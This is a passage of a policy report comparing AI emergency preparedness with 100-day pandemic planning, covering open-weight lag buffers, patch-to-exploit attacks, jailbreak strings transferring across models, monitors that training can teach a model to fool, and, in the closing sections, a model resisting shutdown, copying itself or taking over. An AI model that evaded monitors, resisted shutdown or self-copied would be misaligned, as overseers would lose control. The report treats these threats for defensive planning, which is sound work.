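*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses pandemic planning as one model for how the US government could prepare for AI emergencies whose nature and timing nobody can predict. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha) draws on the International Health Regulations, which give countries deadlines for reporting outbreaks. Neither paper compares AI defence with 100-day vaccines in any detail, so the comparison below is this report's own. It uses the variables from the budget example, mainly how fast harm grows, how much of the risk is unlisted, and how soon and how often a defence works.

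### How much warning defenders get

Defenders often get some warning of a dangerous AI ability, which they usually don't get with a new virus. The ability tends to appear first in a closed model, which runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model catches up months later. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and nobody can recall the copies.

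In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time in between an **adaptation buffer**. She explains that during this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. It is as if virologists had a new virus in the laboratory for several months before it reached the public.

The buffer is shorter than 100 days for some models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the release of each open-weight model's weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a general index of ability. The last column of the table assumes that defenders started work when the closed model came out.

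| Open-weight model | Days behind at release | A defence that took 100 days would have been |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 | 29 days late |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | 30 days early |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 5 days late |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 | 36 days late |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, when it was 93 days behind. But attackers had been able to download it since 4 November, when it was 64 days behind, so the 64-day lag matters more to defenders. A single model's lag can also overstate the buffer. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out in December, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed its score about four weeks earlier, so the buffer for that level of ability was at most 148 days.

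Defenders have had longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry calculated for the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. If a defence took 100 days to develop, roughly 80 to 110 days would remain to install it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. At four months, only about three weeks would remain for installation. The two groups use different tests, so Epoch AI's later, longer estimate does not show that the gap has grown.

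These lags are only a rough guide to how much time defenders have. Companies may have had the same abilities earlier in private models, which gives them and anyone they tell extra time. But attackers can sometimes trick a closed model into helping them or steal its weights, which eliminates the lag. The abilities also keep getting cheaper to use after they become public. AISI paid roughly $85 for a long simulated attack with one of Anthropic's closed models and estimated that the same amount of text from DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, would cost $1.19.

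Developers can lengthen the buffer a little. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A 100-day defence would have been 36 days too late for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a two-week delay would have covered less than half of that gap.

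### What a 100-day response would catch

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months (about 110 days) on mostly software tasks. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(100/110), or about 1.9, in 100 days. By day 100, a defence built against the models of day 0 would face models that can handle tasks almost twice as long.

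Growth may speed up further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in a separate assessment, estimated that abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time for task length halved, task length would grow about 3.5-fold in 100 days.

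Even so, a doubling time of 110 days is slow for an epidemic. If harm in the budget example grew at that rate, it would rise only 1.7-fold between day 14 and day 100. Response capacity alone would cost $20.6 billion a year and stockpiles alone $27.1 billion.

But the harm from a single attack can grow far faster than the abilities of AI models. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between computers, at first doubled the number of infected machines about every 8.5 seconds. It reached most of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Writing it did not require advanced AI. A response that began after a similar attack would come too late to stop the spread, whether it took 100 days or one.

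A 100-day response could therefore work against harm that builds up over months, such as fraud with cloned voices, and against abilities that defenders have already seen in closed models. It would come too late to stop an attack that spreads by itself, or an AI system that had taken control of important computers before anyone noticed.

The 100-day deadline also has no special meaning for AI. It is based on the time people need to make a vaccine and respond to it, while AI agents have found training fixes for measurable faults within 48 hours. A more useful deadline would depend on the threat. If an ability is about to spread, defenders should aim to have protection installed before the first open-weight model matches the closed model that already has it.

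### Whether AI threats come in families

Some AI models are related, like viruses in the same family, because developers often train a new model from an older one's weights or on its answers. This can pass on weaknesses. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of characters that made an open model called Vicuna answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's models but rarely on Claude. The researchers suggested this might be because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

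If descent explains such results, it would help to test a remedy on one model and then on others in its lineage. But this would protect against faults in models, and many AI threats come from people using models that work as intended. Those threats, such as forged videos and cyberattacks, don't share a common descent.

Software flaws fit the vaccine comparison better than misbehaviour by AI models does. Programmers group flaws by type, such as errors in handling memory, and a proof can show that a program has no flaws of a given type. The training experiments suggest that a remedy for a model's misbehaviour works on other cases of the same narrowly defined fault but often not beyond it, and researchers cannot yet predict which cases it will cover.

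In Mengesha's view, AI harms often don't fall into clear categories the way nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks do, and one kind can turn into another, as when a cyberattack disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory. Funders could choose prototype viruses because biologists had spent decades sorting viruses into families, whereas AI researchers would first have to do much of the sorting of AI harms themselves.

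The choice between capacity and stockpiles depends partly on how much of the risk comes from unlisted threats, and that share is just as hard to estimate. Historians can count epidemics over four centuries, but capable AI agents have existed for only a few years.

AI threats may also arrive together, because a more capable general model can improve at hacking, biology and persuasion at the same time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* describes the journalist Derek Thompson's worry about AI quickly becoming dangerous in many new areas. A response team that planned to move its experts from one AI emergency to the next could need them for several at once, just as a flexible vaccine factory could face several viruses at the same time.

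### Who would start the clock

The WHO decides when the G7's 100 days begin, but no organisation can do the same for AI. The countdown could start when a closed model passes a test of some dangerous ability, when a serious incident occurs, or when an open-weight model with the ability comes out. Waiting for the open-weight release would use up all the time between the closed model's test and that release, so defenders need to trust test results from closed models and act on them.

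Those results are open to doubt. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. A negative result is reassuring only if the test would have detected the threat in question, as the false negatives for Bundibugyo virus showed.

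Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said was to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. But a health ministry or a power company that wanted to prepare would learn that progress was speeding up and not much about why.

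Wasil and colleagues proposed several remedies in 2024, including regular government interviews with AI company staff, a hotline whose operators can recognise an AI emergency, and resident inspectors with access to security-relevant information. They also wanted governments to run drills and choose the triggers for an emergency plan in advance. Resident inspectors seem the most valuable of these, because they could see warning signs in a model before its release. A month spent arguing about whether the threat is real would use up almost half of a 64-day buffer.

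A trigger can also be too sensitive. Mengesha notes that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the rules. CEPI's approach of assuming the worst at first would suit steps that cause little disruption, such as briefing hospitals, better than disruptive ones, such as shutting down a widely used model.

### Attackers who learn from the defence

A published software fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Viruses can evolve to escape a vaccine, but publishing information about the vaccine does not help them do so. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 access to fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model produced working attacks on six successive releases, each in under two days. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed, and Mozilla has since repaired another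 flaw that the most recent attacks relied on. Both browsers receive weekly updates.

This kind of attack has already moved beyond experiments. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that in November 2026 Google found an AI tool designed to turn security patches into attacks. A fix may be dangerous within minutes of becoming public. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes fixing a flaw in a library for web servers and seeing strangers probe for exactly that flaw minutes after the proposed fix became public.

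Madhavapeddy also found that AI agents could locate the flaw from a rough idea of what it was. That makes the usual practice of keeping the details secret while users update less effective. Ament and colleagues still recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Both steps would help, but open-source projects, which write their code in public, would have to change how they work.

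Speed has an obvious benefit for vaccines, but publishing a patch quickly can leave users worse off than before if it reaches them slowly, because attackers can learn from the patch what to look for. A developer should therefore measure the response up to when most users have the fix.

There is less evidence that AI models adapt to defences in the same deliberate way, but training can have a similar effect without any planning by the model. If developers keep changing a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, they may end up with a model that behaves better or one whose misbehaviour the monitor cannot detect, and the monitor's results would look the same in both cases. Keeping some tests out of training, as the researchers did with their hidden benchmarks, reduces this risk.

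### Finding a fix and getting it installed

A company that runs a closed model can change it for all its users at once, with no doses to make or transport. AI defences could therefore reach users far faster than CEPI's vaccines could.

How quickly a fix is installed depends largely on who controls the machine. Microsoft published a patch for the flaw six months before the Slammer worm exploited it, but many owners had not installed it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. Hospitals and water companies can be slower still, since an update may interrupt a service that people need. If an open-weight model has a fault, its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it.

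The budget example suggests that when harm grows slowly, money is better spent on raising the success rate than on speed. If harm doubles every 110 days, having protection 20 days sooner saves only about $12 million a year, while raising the success rate from 60% to 70% saves about $5 billion. A fix that nobody installs counts as a failure, so paying technicians to update old hospital computers could be worth far more than finding patches faster. The backlog of unrepaired flaws in Anthropic's ledger also supports this.

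### The case for adapting society

Restricting AI models gets harder as more companies learn to build them, and it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) therefore want governments to do more to reduce the damage an AI ability can do once it has spread.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter essay by a member of the team, applies this to scam emails that AI tailors to each victim. Laws and better detection can discourage people from sending them. Spam filters and public awareness stop some from working, and insurance can repay people who lose money anyway. None of these measures depends on which model wrote the email, so they resemble masks and clean air more than a vaccine.

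The essay compares this with road safety. Deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, partly because of seat belts, crumple zones and changing attitudes to drink-driving. One objection is that there may not be time to learn so slowly with AI. Motorists had been dying in large numbers for half a century by then, and no single crash could kill millions of people.

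Toner's partial answer is that defenders can start adapting during the buffer, before attackers have the ability. She also explains why restricting access cannot work for long. The first model with a given ability may need an enormous computing cluster, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the best models within a year. A ban aimed at terrorists would eventually have to cover ordinary computers, which would be intrusive and ineffective.

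Toner accepts that her approach could fail if several new threats arrived within a few years or if the necessary changes proved too hard. The recent lags make that a serious worry. Two or three months is enough to brief power companies and install urgent patches, but not to replace old control systems. The buffer is most useful to organisations that already have the staff, money and authority to act, which is also why CEPI pays for warm-ready factories.

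Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for **defensive acceleration**. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as secure software, air filtration and fast vaccine production, preferably without giving one government or company control over them. Such technologies could help against threats nobody has listed, and building them doesn't require global agreement.

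Some defenders report results that support his optimism. After using AI to search its own code for flaws, Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". But many tools serve both sides. An attacker can use the same model to find the same flaw, and the software's owner still has to fix it and deliver the fix to users. The attacks on six Firefox releases succeeded even though Mozilla has unusually good security staff. Defensive acceleration looks strongest for things that only defenders need, like air filters and machine-checked proofs.

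*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) concentrates on institutions. It borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another. If AI accidents become routine, a country that limits the damage could gain more from AI over time than one that developed it first. This gives governments a selfish reason to invest in resilience, provided the accidents are small enough to recover from.

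Mengesha is less confident that self-interest will be enough, because a company pays for its preparations while everyone benefits. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies state what they would do in specified scenarios. Companies that broke these commitments could lose a financial bond. The registry would reveal conflicting plans before a crisis, and it might have exposed the lack of a trial sponsor in the Bundibugyo response. But officials may start to treat the listed scenarios as forecasts, as American war planners did in the 1990s.

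### The case for putting prevention first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that preparing to respond is the wrong plan for the worst threat. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI models through training and cannot precisely choose what the models will want. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity. The first system strong enough to overpower humanity would be the first real test, and if the methods failed, nobody would be left to try again. They therefore want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

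The budget example cannot represent such a loss, because its worst outcome costs $500 billion and the next year begins as usual. Having both stockpiles and capacity leaves a 2% chance of the worst outcome each year, or about 18% over ten years. A government might accept that risk for disasters from which its people can recover, but almost no one should accept it if the worst outcome were human extinction, however low the average yearly cost.

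Critics can reply that the argument depends on a sharp divide between systems too weak to be dangerous and systems too strong to stop. If abilities grow gradually, weaker systems will cause smaller disasters first, and people can learn from those disasters. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the lessons would still apply to a much more capable system. The evidence on training gives their doubt some support, since fixes that worked in familiar tests often failed in new situations.

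Another objection is that prevention can fail too. Mengesha argues that even 99% reliability is unlikely to contain every failure in such a complicated system, so somebody has to prepare for the failures that get through. Mengesha still agrees that prevention is the best investment against threats to human survival, and argues only that additional effort should go to resilience.

A halt would also need rival governments to cooperate, which may be impossible. But Toner's reasoning about computing costs supports prevention more strongly here than it does for misuse. Training the most powerful models still takes vast clusters of specialised chips, which governments can monitor far more easily than home computers. Toner says her argument for adaptation does not cover AI takeover, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against it.

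Buterin also treats the two approaches as compatible. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years if the danger became acute. This would be a form of response capacity, but governments would have to build and test it in advance, and use it before a dangerous system could interfere.

Putting prevention first seems right for AI takeover, and METR's October review makes it more urgent. If the present risk is low mainly because models are not capable enough, it will rise as they improve unless the methods for aligning and monitoring them improve too. For misuse of abilities that are already spreading, prevention can gain weeks or months, and most of the protection has to come from other measures.

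### Threats that need a specific defence in advance

The budget example implies that a prepared defence is most valuable when the threat is known, harm arrives too fast for anyone to respond, and an attacker cannot easily switch to something else. Four AI threats meet these conditions well enough to justify a specific defence now.

| Threat | Defence to prepare | Why a later response would fail |
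|---|---|---|
| AI helps someone make a known pathogen, such as smallpox | Screening of DNA orders; stored vaccine | The outbreak may start in several places at once |
| AI-assisted attack on known flaws in power, water or hospital systems | Installing existing patches and testing manual backups | The attack can spread in minutes |
| Theft of a dangerous model's weights | Strong security before training begins | Nobody can recall the copies |
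| A model resists shutdown or copies itself elsewhere | Isolated computers and shutdown procedures that staff have practised | The model may block or outrun the people responding |

Defence against AI-assisted pathogens is the closest to an ordinary stockpile. In 2025 Toner judged that AI models were already close enough to helping novices create known pathogens that work on defences should start. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against a list of dangerous sequences. The list does not cover undescribed pathogens, but inventing one is much harder than copying smallpox. Protective equipment would help against both known and new pathogens, so governments should store it too.

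Patching known flaws is a weaker defence on its own, because an attacker who finds one flaw patched can ask an AI model to look for another. It is still worth doing for systems whose failure would kill people, since each patch slows the attacker down. Manual backups, such as valves that staff can turn by hand, work whichever flaw the attacker finds.

Securing model weights has to come first. Wasil and colleagues warned that leaked weights could badly weaken a government's ability to respond, and wanted protection in place before developers built sufficiently capable systems. Theft would also end the adaptation buffer immediately, so spending on security protects the time that every other defender is counting on.

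Shutdown procedures are the least certain of the four, because nobody has tried them against a system that could seriously resist. Drills with today's models can test whether staff know whom to call and whether the switches work, but not whether a much more capable model would stop people from reaching the switches.
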